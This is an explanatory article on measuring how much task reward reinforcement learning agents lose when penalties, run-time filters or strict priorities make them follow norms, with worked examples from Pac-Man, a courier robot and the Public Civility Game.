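# How much task reward reinforcement learning agents lose by following norms: what the experiments measured

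## Agents, task rewards and norms

Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically towards people and other machines. Part of it concerns reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn a task by trial and error, gaining points when they do well and losing points when they do badly. The agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most points, and that behaviour may break a law or hurt someone if the designer set no penalty for the harm. Researchers therefore give the agent norms, such as staying off a dangerous road or helping the injured, as well as a task. They then record how often the agent still breaks the norms and how many task points it earns.

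Most of this work is recent. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven publication databases for papers that appeared before 4 January 2024 and kept 62 of the 605 results (a figure caption in the review gives 48). Machine ethics as a whole has grown since a workshop in 2006, but the reinforcement learning part began its steady rise only in 2020, and 2023 was its busiest year. The reviewers also found that research teams seldom share a test world and generally compare their agents with agents that have no ethics, not with a rival method. These comparisons help show how much reward agents lose by following a norm, but they are less useful for ranking the methods. If one team reports a loss of 10 per cent and another a loss of 30, the difference may be due to their test worlds.

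### How an agent learns a task

At each step the agent is in some state (in an arcade game, the positions of the player, the opponents and the remaining food), picks an action, receives a reward, which may be negative, and moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

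$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a prize of 500 points ten steps away counts for about 174 points now. Q-learning, the algorithm behind many of the experiments, estimates a number Q(s, a) for every state and action: the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The estimates start out as guesses. After each step, which brought some reward r and led to some state s′, the algorithm corrects the guess it had used:

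$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference each update adds to the old estimate. Once the estimates have converged, the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

The simplest version keeps its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action, so it works only in small worlds. For larger ones, researchers replace the table with a neural network (a deep Q-network, or DQN) or train a network to be the policy itself, for instance with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. A network only approximates the best policy. When a norm-following agent built this way scores badly, following the norm may reduce the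 reward it can earn, or the training may have gone poorly, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The papers report scores in undiscounted points, averaged over many test episodes, where an episode is one run of the world from start to finish.

### What a norm is

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) defines norms as rules for ideal ethical, social or legal behaviour. Because norms describe ideal behaviour, an agent can break them, unlike a physical limit such as a maze wall. The experimenters record a violation each time it does. The terms for the kinds of norm come from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission.

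An obligation is something the agent must do, such as returning a borrowed car to a friend by noon, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). A prohibition is something the agent must not do, such as driving through a red light. Logicians treat a prohibition as an obligation to refrain from an act. Many obligations also have a time condition. The car can be returned at any moment before noon, while a driver in a village has to keep below the speed limit the whole way through.

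In one sense, anything that no norm prohibits is permitted, but that kind of permission adds nothing to the rules. The experiments use a stronger kind, an explicit permission that overrides a prohibition in particular circumstances. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law, under which you may not proceed at a red light but in some places may turn right at one if it is safe. Someone has to specify what counts as safe. Someone also has to specify that turning right counts as proceeding, because otherwise the permission would not be an exception to the prohibition. Exceptions restore some of the reward that the prohibition took away. An agent that doesn't use them breaks no rule, but it over-complies, meaning that it gives up reward the norms permit. For example, an agent that never turns right on red waits at lights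 where it could have driven on.

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect only after the agent has broken another norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library fine, where you ought to return your books by the due date, and if you do not, you must pay. Logicians have struggled with such rules since the 1960s, and designers of agents face a practical version of the problem. Suppose the designer writes one combined requirement, "return the books on time, and if you are late, pay the fine". A borrower who is already late has failed the whole requirement, so paying no longer improves anything. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) avoid this by penalizing each breach separately, so that an agent that has broken the first norm still has a reason to obey the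 second.

Norms can also conflict. A parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, but the speed limit forbids it. Neufeld sees no reason to punish the parent for speeding, but would consider a penalty if the agent's own earlier choices had caused the conflict, and leaves open how a program should tell the two situations apart. A study that counts every violation will report more of them than one that excuses unavoidable violations, even if the agents behave identically.

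### Three ways of imposing norms

The most common method subtracts a fixed number of points, the penalty weight, from the reward for each violation during training, so the agent learns to avoid violations as it would any other loss. The 2024 paper on restraining bolts formalizes this method as the normative restraining bolt, a list of violation conditions written in temporal logic, each with its own penalty. Where a permission applies, the bolt restores the subtracted points. The bolt penalizes violations because an agent that earns points for every compliant step can gain by taking longer, since steps where no norm applies also count as compliant. Some researchers still reward compliance.

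A run-time filter restricts which actions a agent can take as it runs, without changing its training. The main example is the normative supervisor, a separate module that translates the current state and the norms into logical statements and passes them to a theorem prover. The prover determines which actions the norms forbid, the supervisor removes them, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If every available action breaks some norm, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates and allows only those that violate the least.

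Strict priority ranks the norms above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for an additional violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns two Q-functions, one for expected reward and one for expected violations. The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Designers can also rank the norms among themselves this way, as in the ordered restraining bolts that Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) summarises, where each norm is a separate objective. Strict priority has a drawback when outcomes depend on chance. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler imagine a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none,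 so under strict priority the car never leaves.

### The test worlds

The papers on formally specified norms use Pac-Man more often than any other environment. The player moves through a maze and eats food pellets while ghosts wander at random. The player earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for winning by clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for every step. Colliding with a ghost ends the game and loses the player 500 points. A few power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The usual norm forbids eating ghosts, and researchers call the game with this norm the vegan version.

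These rules put a rough ceiling on how much reward an agent can lose by following the norm. The maze that Neufeld and colleagues used in 2026 has 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Its maximum score is 1,795: 550 for the food, 500 for the win and 800 for eating both ghosts twice, less 55 steps. A ban on eating ghosts therefore puts about 45 per cent of the maximum out of reach. Neufeld had earlier used a much smaller maze with 11 pellets and one ghost. The best score there without eating the ghost is 599, and eating it would add 200, so the same ban removes roughly a quarter of the maximum. The difference comes entirely from how many points each maze offers for eating ghosts.

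In the Travelling Merchant world, an agent crosses a map and earns points for collecting wood and ore and for unloading them at a market on the far side. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the agent can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. Norms may forbid the agent to enter those areas or to cut wood, or may require it to reach the market before sunset.

In traffic simulations, the agent shares the road with other users, and courtesy and caution can slow it down. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) simulates an encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle, in which the agent chooses at each moment whether to carry on, accelerate or decelerate.

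In errand and rescue gridworlds, the agent travels across a grid of squares to a destination and meets something it ought to deal with on the way. In the "public civility game", rubbish blocks the path, and the agent should make a detour to put it in a bin, although throwing it at the other agents would be quicker. Simpler gridworlds mark some squares as forbidden, and Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see what was specifically ethical about many of these. This objection matters less when measuring lost reward, because the agent loses reward by walking round a forbidden square whatever the reason for the ban.

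In gridworlds with several agents, the norms usually concern sharing, for example whether an agent that forages well should leave food for others or may steal theirs. The review found that only this family of examples had been widely adopted in the field. Researchers who use these examples tend to measure whether the community can support all its members, so one agent may gain from another's loss.

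Text adventures describe the world in written passages, and the agent chooses or types what its character does next. The agent earns points for progress in the story, and researchers have labelled many of the possible acts as harmful, so each playthrough produces both a task score and a count of harmful acts.

Whatever the environment, measuring how much task reward an agent loses by following norms requires two agents that differ as little as possible apart from the norms. In the pedestrian and vehicle study, the two agents share the same inputs, actions, network design, training algorithm and randomised opponents. The baseline agent learns from the task score alone, while the other also receives rewards for keeping to three social principles, one of which is that others should be able to predict the outcome of its behaviour. Any systematic difference in their task scores therefore comes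 from the added rewards. Experiments with a run-time filter allow an even closer comparison, because they can test the same trained agent with the filter on and with it off.

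## How the cost of compliance is calculated

The cost of compliance is the baseline agent's task reward minus the norm-following agent's task reward. Researchers report it in points or as a percentage of the baseline's reward.

In an invented example, a robot courier earns 50 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends with the delivery. The shortest route takes 10 steps and crosses a private garden, where the robot can pick up an apple worth another 20 points, so the best total is 60. If a norm forbids the robot to enter the garden, it has to take a 16-step route around it, misses the apple, and can earn at most 34. A perfect norm-following agent would therefore score 26 points, or 43 per cent, less than a perfect baseline agent.

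### The price of morality

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), define a cost for perfect agents. They call a policy moral if it satisfies a stated moral principle ρ, such as never entering certain states. The optimal moral policy, π*<sub>ρ</sub>, has the highest value among the moral policies, and the optimal amoral policy, π*, has the highest value of all. The price of morality, ψ, is the largest difference between their values in any state:

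$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty = \max_{s}\,\bigl|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s)\bigr|$$

Here V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the discounted return that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π.

The maximum covers every state, including states that a norm-following agent would never reach. Suppose the courier is at the garden gate, two steps along the shortest route. Without discounting, it could still earn 62 points by going through the garden. Under the norm, it would have to walk back and take the long way, earning only 32. The loss is therefore 30 points from the gate, compared with 26 from the start. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), mention the mean, median and sum over states as alternatives. They prefer the maximum because it is conservative and because an average could hide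 a few badly affected states. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (2023), instead report the loss from the start state, which is closer to what an experimenter measures by running two agents from the beginning.

The price of morality also differs from a measured compliance cost because it is discounted, while experimenters usually report undiscounted points. With a discount factor of 0.9, 50 points count for about 17 if they are ten steps away and about 9 if they are sixteen steps away. A detour that lengthens the route from ten steps to sixteen lowers the courier's raw score by only 6 points, but it removes almost half the discounted value of the delivery.

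Svegliato and colleagues compute both policies exactly. They solve a linear programme whose unknowns are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, and they add the moral principle as a constraint. This requires a complete model of the environment but no training, so the calculated loss of reward contains no learning errors. If no policy satisfies the principle, the programme has no solution and the loss is undefined. This can happen in the test worlds. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a Pac-Man who is cornered between two scared ghosts and has to eat one. An ethical-optimal policy still exists in such a game, because it only has to violate the norms as little as possible.

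The total reward an agent loses by following several norms can't be calculated by adding up the losses from each norm alone. Stojanovski and colleagues found that norms that caused no loss on their own could increase the total loss when combined with others. The same could happen to the courier. Banning the road around the garden causes no loss by itself, because the best route doesn't use that road. Combined with the ban on the garden, it forces a longer detour than the garden ban alone.

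### Why percentages can mislead

The courier's 43 per cent loss depends on how many points the designer awards for a delivery. If the parcel were worth 500 points, the best totals would be 510 and 484, and the same 26-point loss would be 5 per cent. If the parcel were worth nothing and the robot still had to deliver it, the totals would be 10 and −16, and the loss would be 260 per cent. The robot takes the same two routes in all three versions. If the baseline total were zero, the percentage would be undefined, and if the baseline were negative, a loss would have a minus sign unless the researcher dropped the sign.

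In the driving experiments of Svegliato and colleagues, the reward is the duration of each action, so the percentage measures extra travel time relative to the fastest trip and can exceed 100. Stojanovski and colleagues rebuilt the same driving scenario and, in one case, found 127.73 per cent extra travel time where the original had 94.43 per cent. They caution that such percentages are meaningful only relative to how the modeller constructed the task reward.

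Points have the opposite weakness, because doubling every reward in a game doubles the points lost through compliance but leaves the percentage unchanged. Both figures are therefore useful, along with the scoring rules. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), gives both for a simulated agent that takes a longer path across a library to avoid disturbing people. The agent loses 12.7 points, or 15.2 per cent.

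### Separating the environment from imperfect learning

Four quantities are enough to separate the effect of a norm from the effects of imperfect training. Let J* be the best possible task reward and J*<sub>N</sub> the best possible under the norms, that is, the reward of an ethical-optimal policy. Let J<sub>0</sub> be what the trained baseline agent actually earns and J<sub>N</sub> what the trained norm-following agent earns. Measuring both agents against J* gives

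$$J_0 - J_N = (J^* - J_N) - (J^* - J_0)$$

and the first bracket splits at J*<sub>N</sub>:

$$J_0 - J_N = (J^* - J^*_N) + (J^*_N - J_N) - (J^* - J_0)$$

The first term, J* − J*<sub>N</sub>, is the reward that even perfect agents would lose by following the norms in that environment. It can't be negative, because the norms only narrow the choice of policies. The second term is how far the norm-following agent falls short of the best it could do within the norms. The third is how far the baseline falls short of the best possible reward without the norms. This term is subtracted, so a weak baseline lowers the measured cost.

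For the courier, J* is 60 and J*<sub>N</sub> is 34. The table shows four pairs of trained agents.

| Pair of agents | J<sub>0</sub> | J<sub>N</sub> | Measured cost | J* − J*<sub>N</sub> | J*<sub>N</sub> − J<sub>N</sub> | J* − J<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both well trained | 58 | 32 | 26 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Badly trained baseline | 32 | 32 | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Badly trained norm-following agent | 58 | 10 | 48 | 26 | 24 | 2 |
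| Norm-following agent that still crosses the garden in one episode out of four | 58 | 40.5 | 17.5 | 26 | −6.5 | 2 |

In the first row, the two learning errors cancel, so the measured loss of reward equals the true loss. In the second, the baseline agent performs so poorly that following the norm appears to lose no reward, although the norm still lowers the achievable reward by 26 points. If the baseline were even worse, the norm-following agent would appear to gain from the norm. In the third row, the measured loss is too large because almost half of its 48 points comes from poor training.

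The second term is negative in the last row because the agent sometimes takes the forbidden route and gets the apple, so it earns more than any compliant policy could. A low cost of compliance may therefore mean only that the agent still breaks the norm.

In practice, J* and J*<sub>N</sub> are often unknown. Researchers can calculate them exactly in a small gridworld, as Svegliato and colleagues do. In a larger game they may know only an upper bound, such as the maximum score of 1,795 in the large Pac-Man maze. The baselines of Neufeld and colleagues earned about 83 per cent of that maximum. Some of the shortfall may be bad luck that no policy could avoid, because the ghosts move at random.

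### Where the lost points go

A second method splits the lost reward into three parts using only records of what the trained agents did: reward that the norm forbids, reward lost to detours and delays, and gains or losses on the rest of the task. For the well-trained couriers, the baseline robot takes 12 steps and the norm-following robot takes 18. Of the 26 points lost, 20 are for the forbidden apple and 6 are for the extra steps. The rest of the task is unaffected because both robots always deliver the parcel.

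This split is most useful when the total looks harmless. For example, if the badly trained baseline from the table delivers the parcel in nine episodes out of ten, picks up the apple in half of them and takes 23 steps on average, it earns 45 + 10 − 23 = 32 points. The norm-following robot also earns 32 points (50 − 18). Compared with this baseline, it loses 10 points in apples but gains 5 from taking fewer steps and 5 from more reliable deliveries. The total cost is zero only because the real loss in apples is offset by two gains that better training of the baseline would remove.

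In Pac-Man, the forbidden reward is the points for eating ghosts, the lost time is the extra steps, and the rest of the task is eating the food and surviving. Agents can do better on the rest of the task when they comply. In Neufeld and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned not to eat ghosts won somewhat more games than the baselines, which offset part of the points they lost by not eating ghosts.

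Some norms don't forbid any reward and only slow the agent down. The library agent walks further, and a car that slows down for pedestrians loses time even if it keeps to the same route. But a delay can also make the agent fail the task. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) uses a simulated rescue mission in which an agent must pick up an assigned victim before a deadline and bring him to safety. Some agents go straight through hazardous areas, while others go around them and risk arriving too late. If a detour makes the agent miss the deadline, a researcher could count the lost rescue as lost time or as a loss on the rest of the task. Either choice is reasonable, but studies that choose differently would divide the same loss differently.

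### What a cost figure needs beside it

To interpret a compliance cost, readers need to know how many violations remain, how many times the researchers trained each agent, how they chose the penalties, and how much training each agent received.

The courier that still crosses the garden shows why the remaining violations matter. Where possible, the count should list unavoidable violations, such as the cornered Pac-Man's, separately.

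The number of training runs matters because learning is partly random, so two agents with identical settings can end up with different policies. Testing one policy for thousands of episodes measures that policy precisely, but doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 policies for each setting and tested each for 10,000 episodes. In one of their experiments, agents learned from images of the game and had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. These agents averaged 1,260 points against a baseline of 1,497, a loss of 237 points. The result marked as the best was 1,500, so reporting only that result would have shown no loss.

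A penalty can be too small to enforce a norm, or so large that it inflates the measured cost of compliance. The courier gains 26 points by crossing the garden, so only a penalty above 26 would keep it out. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a method for finding this threshold, which uses the smallest weight on the ethical rewards that still guarantees an ethical-optimal policy. If chance plays no part, a penalty of 5,000 would lead the courier to the same route as a penalty of 27. But if the courier has a 1 per cent chance of slipping into the garden on each trip, the smaller penalty reduces the average reward per trip by 0.27 points and the larger one by 50. Because 50 points is more than the trip earns, a courier that was free to refuse the job would stay at home. The measured cost would then be the loss of the whole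 delivery, and much of it would come from the designer's choice of penalty.

Even specialists find it hard to set these penalties by hand. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a simulated car obey driving rules that allowed one minor violation per trip on average. Most of the policies the experts produced by changing the reward function were either faster than the rules allowed or slower than necessary. When they instead stated the rules as a separate constraint, every policy was optimal and used exactly the one permitted violation. The task loss from a hand-written penalty can therefore depend on who wrote it.

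Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties automatically. For each set of norms, they tried 100 settings between 50 and 5,000 points and scored each on a combination of task reward and compliance. They then trained new agents with the chosen penalties, because the highest of 100 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. In the merchant world, they found different penalties from those given by an earlier method, which calculates the smallest sufficient penalties, but the agent learned the same policy.

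The two agents can also differ in how much training they involve. In the Pac-Man study, the baseline DQN trained for 20 million steps and the DQN agent that learned not to eat ghosts trained for 2.5 million, which preliminary tests had suggested was enough. However, the norm-following agent also required a search for penalties, which the baseline did not. The researchers averaged the results of five policies for each penalty setting, so they trained 500 policies for each set of norms before the final evaluation.

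Nobody appears to have counted how often papers report all this information. Vishwanath and colleagues classify the literature by the part of the algorithm that researchers modify, by ethical theory and by test world, but not by which results papers report, and they call systematic evaluation an open problem. In a small sample of papers, remaining violations are the easiest to find. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* lists the number of ghosts eaten, the percentage of games won, and the average and maximum scores. Neufeld and colleagues report the same four figures. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* controls for training effort by matching the training of its two agents. Penalties are often chosen less systematically. According to Robohub, normative restraining bolts originally relied on trial and error to set them. Svegliato and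 colleagues calculate the loss exactly, so training runs and training effort don't apply, but they give their driving results only as percentages, so a reader can't recover how many seconds each norm added.

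## The trade-off curve between reward and compliance

Researchers measure the reward lost to compliance by comparing two agents at one penalty setting. With a smaller penalty, the norm-following agent might have lost less reward and broken the norm more often. To see the range of options, researchers plot many policies on a chart with task reward on one axis and violations on the other.

### The Pareto frontier and the convex hull

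One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose an agent can follow any of these four:

| Policy | Task reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 |
| B | 18 | 1 |
| C | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 12 | 0 |

All four are on the frontier, because each policy earns less than the one above it but commits fewer violations. A policy with 13 points and 1 violation would be off the frontier, since B earns 5 points more with the same number of violations. Neufeld calls two policies incomparable when each is better on one objective, as A and D are, so choosing between such policies requires a judgement about how much reward is worth giving up to avoid a violation.

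Designers usually make that judgement by setting the penalty weight, w. These are the four policies' totals, task reward minus w points per violation, at different weights:

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 14.25 | 12 | A |
| 3 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 12 | B |
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 11.75 | 12 | B |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 11.25 | 12 | D |

A has the highest total when the weight is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 6, and D when it is above 6. C is never the best, because it beats B only when the weight is above 7 and beats D only when the weight is below 5. C comes closest at a weight of 6, where it totals 11.5 and B and D both total 12.

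The convex hull is the set of policies that are best for some fixed weight, here A, B and D. On the chart, C falls just short of the straight line between B and D. The midpoint of that line is 15 points with 0.5 violations, half a point better than C. An agent could reach the midpoint on average by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between B and D. If such randomised policies are acceptable, C isn't on the frontier. If they are not, perhaps because chance shouldn't decide whether an agent keeps a rule, C stays on the frontier, but no penalty can produce it. The designer would need another method, such as capping violations at 0.5 per episode and maximising reward under the cap.

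### The penalty weight as a price

The smallest weight that secures full compliance follows from a short calculation. Write r for a policy's task reward and v for its violations. D beats a rival policy π when

$$r_D - w\,v_D > r_\pi - w\,v_\pi$$

If π commits more violations than D, this rearranges to

$$w > \frac{r_\pi - r_D}{v_\pi - v_D}$$

The fraction is the reward lost per violation avoided when the agent switches from π to D. It is 8/3 (about 2.7) for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. The weight has to exceed the fraction for every rival, so the threshold is 6, the largest of the three.

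The reward lost per violation avoided increases along the hull as violations fall. Moving from A to B loses 1 point per violation avoided, and moving from B to D loses 6. The loss per violation can't decrease, because the policy in the middle would then lie below the line between its neighbours and wouldn't be on the hull. The threshold is therefore the slope of the last segment, which is the steepest. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, use the same ratio in a proof, but take its maximum over every state as well as every rival policy, so that the weight is large enough in every state.

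The agent avoids a violation when the weight exceeds the reward that the violation would earn. At a weight of 4, it avoids the two violations that would earn 1 point each and still commits the one that earns 6. The threshold equals the reward lost by avoiding the last violation, so multiplying it by the number of violations gives only an upper limit on the total loss. Moving from A to D avoids three violations and loses 8 points, but three times the threshold of 6 is 18. A penalty well above the threshold is an even poorer guide to the loss.

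Behaviour also changes in jumps as the penalty grows, because the best policy changes only when the penalty exceeds the reward lost by avoiding a violation. Raising the weight from 1.1 to 5.9 does not change the best policy, but raising it from 5.9 to 6.1 removes the last violation along with 6 points of reward. A sweep of penalties, such as the 100 settings that researchers tried for each set of norms in Pac-Man, can therefore include many consecutive settings that produce the same behaviour. The jumps are less sharp with trained networks, because the two best policies have almost equal totals after penalties near a threshold, and a small learning error can change which one the network learns.

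Avoiding the last violations can mean giving up a very large amount of reward. Suppose D causes an accidental violation once in a hundred episodes, and the agent can prevent it only by staying at home and earning nothing. It then gives up 12 points per episode to avoid 0.01 of a violation, which is 1,200 points per violation avoided. At weights between about 6 and 1,200, the agent does its job and rarely breaks the norm. Above 1,200, it stays at home. A self-driving car that never leaves its garage is at this far end of its curve, and a designer who wants the car to drive has to accept a point with more violations.

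### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

In a small world with known rules, researchers can calculate the threshold before training. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar do this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) for an agent with a task reward function and two ethical ones. One ethical function subtracts points for breaking norms, and the other adds points for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if it has the best possible total on both ethical functions, and ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward among ethical policies. Being ethical in this sense requires more than compliance, because a policy that breaks no norm but skips a praiseworthy act doesn't qualify. Assuming that at least one ethical policy exists, they prove that some finite weight on the ethical rewards makes every optimal policy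 ethical-optimal, and that both ethical functions can have the same weight.

The method has three steps. The first finds the convex hull with convex hull value iteration, an algorithm Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration keeps one estimated value for each state and repeatedly updates it to the highest total any action gives, where the total is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With several reward functions, the highest total depends on the weight, which isn't known yet, so convex hull value iteration keeps a set of value vectors for each state, with one entry per reward function. At each update it adds the immediate rewards to the discounted vectors of the next state, pools the results for all actions, and discards every vector that isn't best for any weight. When the sets stop changing, the set at the start state is the hull. If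 the hull contains n policies, the calculation takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues shorten it by computing only the part of the hull where both ethical functions have the same positive weight.

The second step picks the policy on the hull with the highest ethical value. The third step finds a weight at which this policy beats every other policy on the hull in every state. Each comparison is an inequality whose only unknown is the weight, so solving it takes simple arithmetic.

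A 2022 journal version by Rodriguez-Soto et al., *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, shortens the third step by comparing the ethical-optimal policy only with the policy that has the second-highest ethical value on the hull. This amounts to measuring the slope of the hull's last segment, so the hull must be computed first. In the example with four policies, C is closest to D in violations, and comparing the two gives a weight of 5. But B is still the best policy at a weight of 5.5, so a designer who skipped the hull would set the penalty too low.

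This calculation also connects penalties with strict priority. The 2023 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proves that, in a world with finitely many states and actions, every policy that is best under a strict ranking of objectives lies on the convex hull, so some set of fixed weights always gives the same result as the ranking. The weights can be small, and in one of the paper's examples, with four possible actions and three ranked values, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. In a small Pac-Man game, Neufeld likewise found that weighting and strict priority led to the same policy, whatever the size of the punishment. The size doesn't matter if the designer recalculates the weight, because a punishment ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight.

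The 2023 algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the number of values, though it handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a simulated autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how the researchers ranked the values.

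### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Public Civility Game, the gridworld with rubbish in the agent's path. Two agents start at opposite sides of a small grid and head for their own destinations. Only the left agent learns, and the other's behaviour is fixed. The learning agent loses 1 point per step and earns 20 points for reaching its goal. Throwing the rubbish at the other agent breaks a norm and carries a 10-point penalty before weighting. Pushing the rubbish into a bin is praiseworthy and earns 10 ethical points.

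Three policies lie on the hull in the 2021 paper. An agent with the unethical policy throws the rubbish at the other agent, one with the "regimented" policy follows the norm but doesn't use the bin, and one with the ethical policy puts the rubbish in the bin.

| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praiseworthy value | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
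| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Each threshold is a slope, the task value lost divided by the penalty avoided or the ethical points gained. Obeying the norm loses 2.40 points of task value and avoids 10 points of penalty, so the first threshold is 0.24. Using the bin loses a further 1.68 points and gains 2.4 ethical points, so the second is 0.7. The researchers set the weight at 0.71, just above the second threshold.

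The ethical policy's task value is 4.08 points below the unethical policy's, a loss of 87 per cent. Following the norm accounts for 2.40 of those points, or 51 per cent of the unethical policy's value, and the praiseworthy act accounts for the rest. If compliance means only not breaking norms, the loss from compliance is therefore 51 per cent.

Both percentages are large for such a small detour because the task values are discounted. The journal version gives a discount factor of 0.7, which is unusually low. With that factor, the three task values are exactly those of agents that take three, four and five steps, losing 1 point per step, before collecting the 20 points. Without discounting, these agents would earn 17, 16 and 15 points. Obeying the norm would then reduce the reward by 1 point, or about 6 per cent. Using the bin as well, for two extra steps in total, would reduce it by 2 points,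 or about 12 per cent instead of 87.

Discounting also accounts for most of the reward an agent loses by using the bin. An agent about to reach its goal loses 7 points if it has to wait one more step. It loses 1 point for the step and 6 because discounting reduces the value of the 20-point prize to 14. The smallest bonus for using the bin that changes the agent's behaviour is also 7 points (a weight of 0.7 multiplied by 10 ethical points). Without discounting, any bonus above 1 point would be enough.

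In the journal version, the penalty and the bonus are each 1 point instead of 10, and the other agent has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start. The unethical and ethical policies keep their task values of 4.67 and 0.59. The threshold weight rises from 0.7 to 7 because the bonus is ten times smaller, so the weighted bonus at the threshold is still worth 7 task points. A weight therefore has meaning only alongside the size of the reward it multiplies.

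The regimented policy does change, and now has a task value of 1.43 and an ethical value of 0.12. Both are halfway between the values for an agent that never uses the bin and one that always does, which is consistent with a policy that uses the bin in half the episodes. Switching from the unethical policy to the regimented one loses 3.24 points, but part of that loss comes from the trips to the bin, so not all of it can be attributed to the norm.

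The researchers also trained a Q-learning agent in the game for 5,000 iterations. It learned to use the bin, and its task value settled at 0.59 in fewer than 1,500 episodes. (The article's account of this training gives a weight of 0.71 and an ethical value of 2.4, which belong to the 2021 scoring.) The trained agent lost exactly as much task value as the calculation predicted, so imperfect learning caused no further loss, as one would expect in a world this small.

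### Frontiers measured with trained agents

When a world is too large for researchers to compute the hull exactly, they train an agent at each of many weights and plot the results. Each point depends on how well the training went, so the true frontier can be better than the plotted one, and a policy may look optimal only because training didn't produce a better one.

In an early example, Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed an agent in a burning warehouse laid out as a grid. The agent's task was to spend as much time as possible on a goal square, which could represent calling the fire brigade or putting out the fire. Lost workers wander about the building, and the agent can save them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps. Saving workers earns no task reward. The agent learns that norm from ten human demonstrations, in which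 people mostly went after the workers and ignored the goal square. The method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains one network to tell the demonstrators' moves from the agent's and rewards the agent for moves that resemble the demonstrators'.

Peschl combined the two rewards as λ times the learned norm reward plus (1 − λ) times the task reward, and trained an agent for a million steps at each of several values of λ. The results chart plots the number of people saved and the time on the goal square, averaged over 100 episodes, against λ. At λ = 0.1, the agent pursued its task while also saving people as the demonstrators had. Peschl concludes that the agent performs its task optimally, given that it respects the norm. This conclusion places the agent on the trade-off frontier, but the agent may still lose task reward, because every step it spends fetching a worker is a step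 away from the goal square.

At λ = 0.1, a unit of norm reward counts for one ninth as much as a unit of task reward. This ratio doesn't show how much task reward the agent gives up per person saved, because a network produces the norm reward in units that have no fixed meaning. In the Public Civility Game, the meaning of the weight is clear because the designers defined the penalty themselves.

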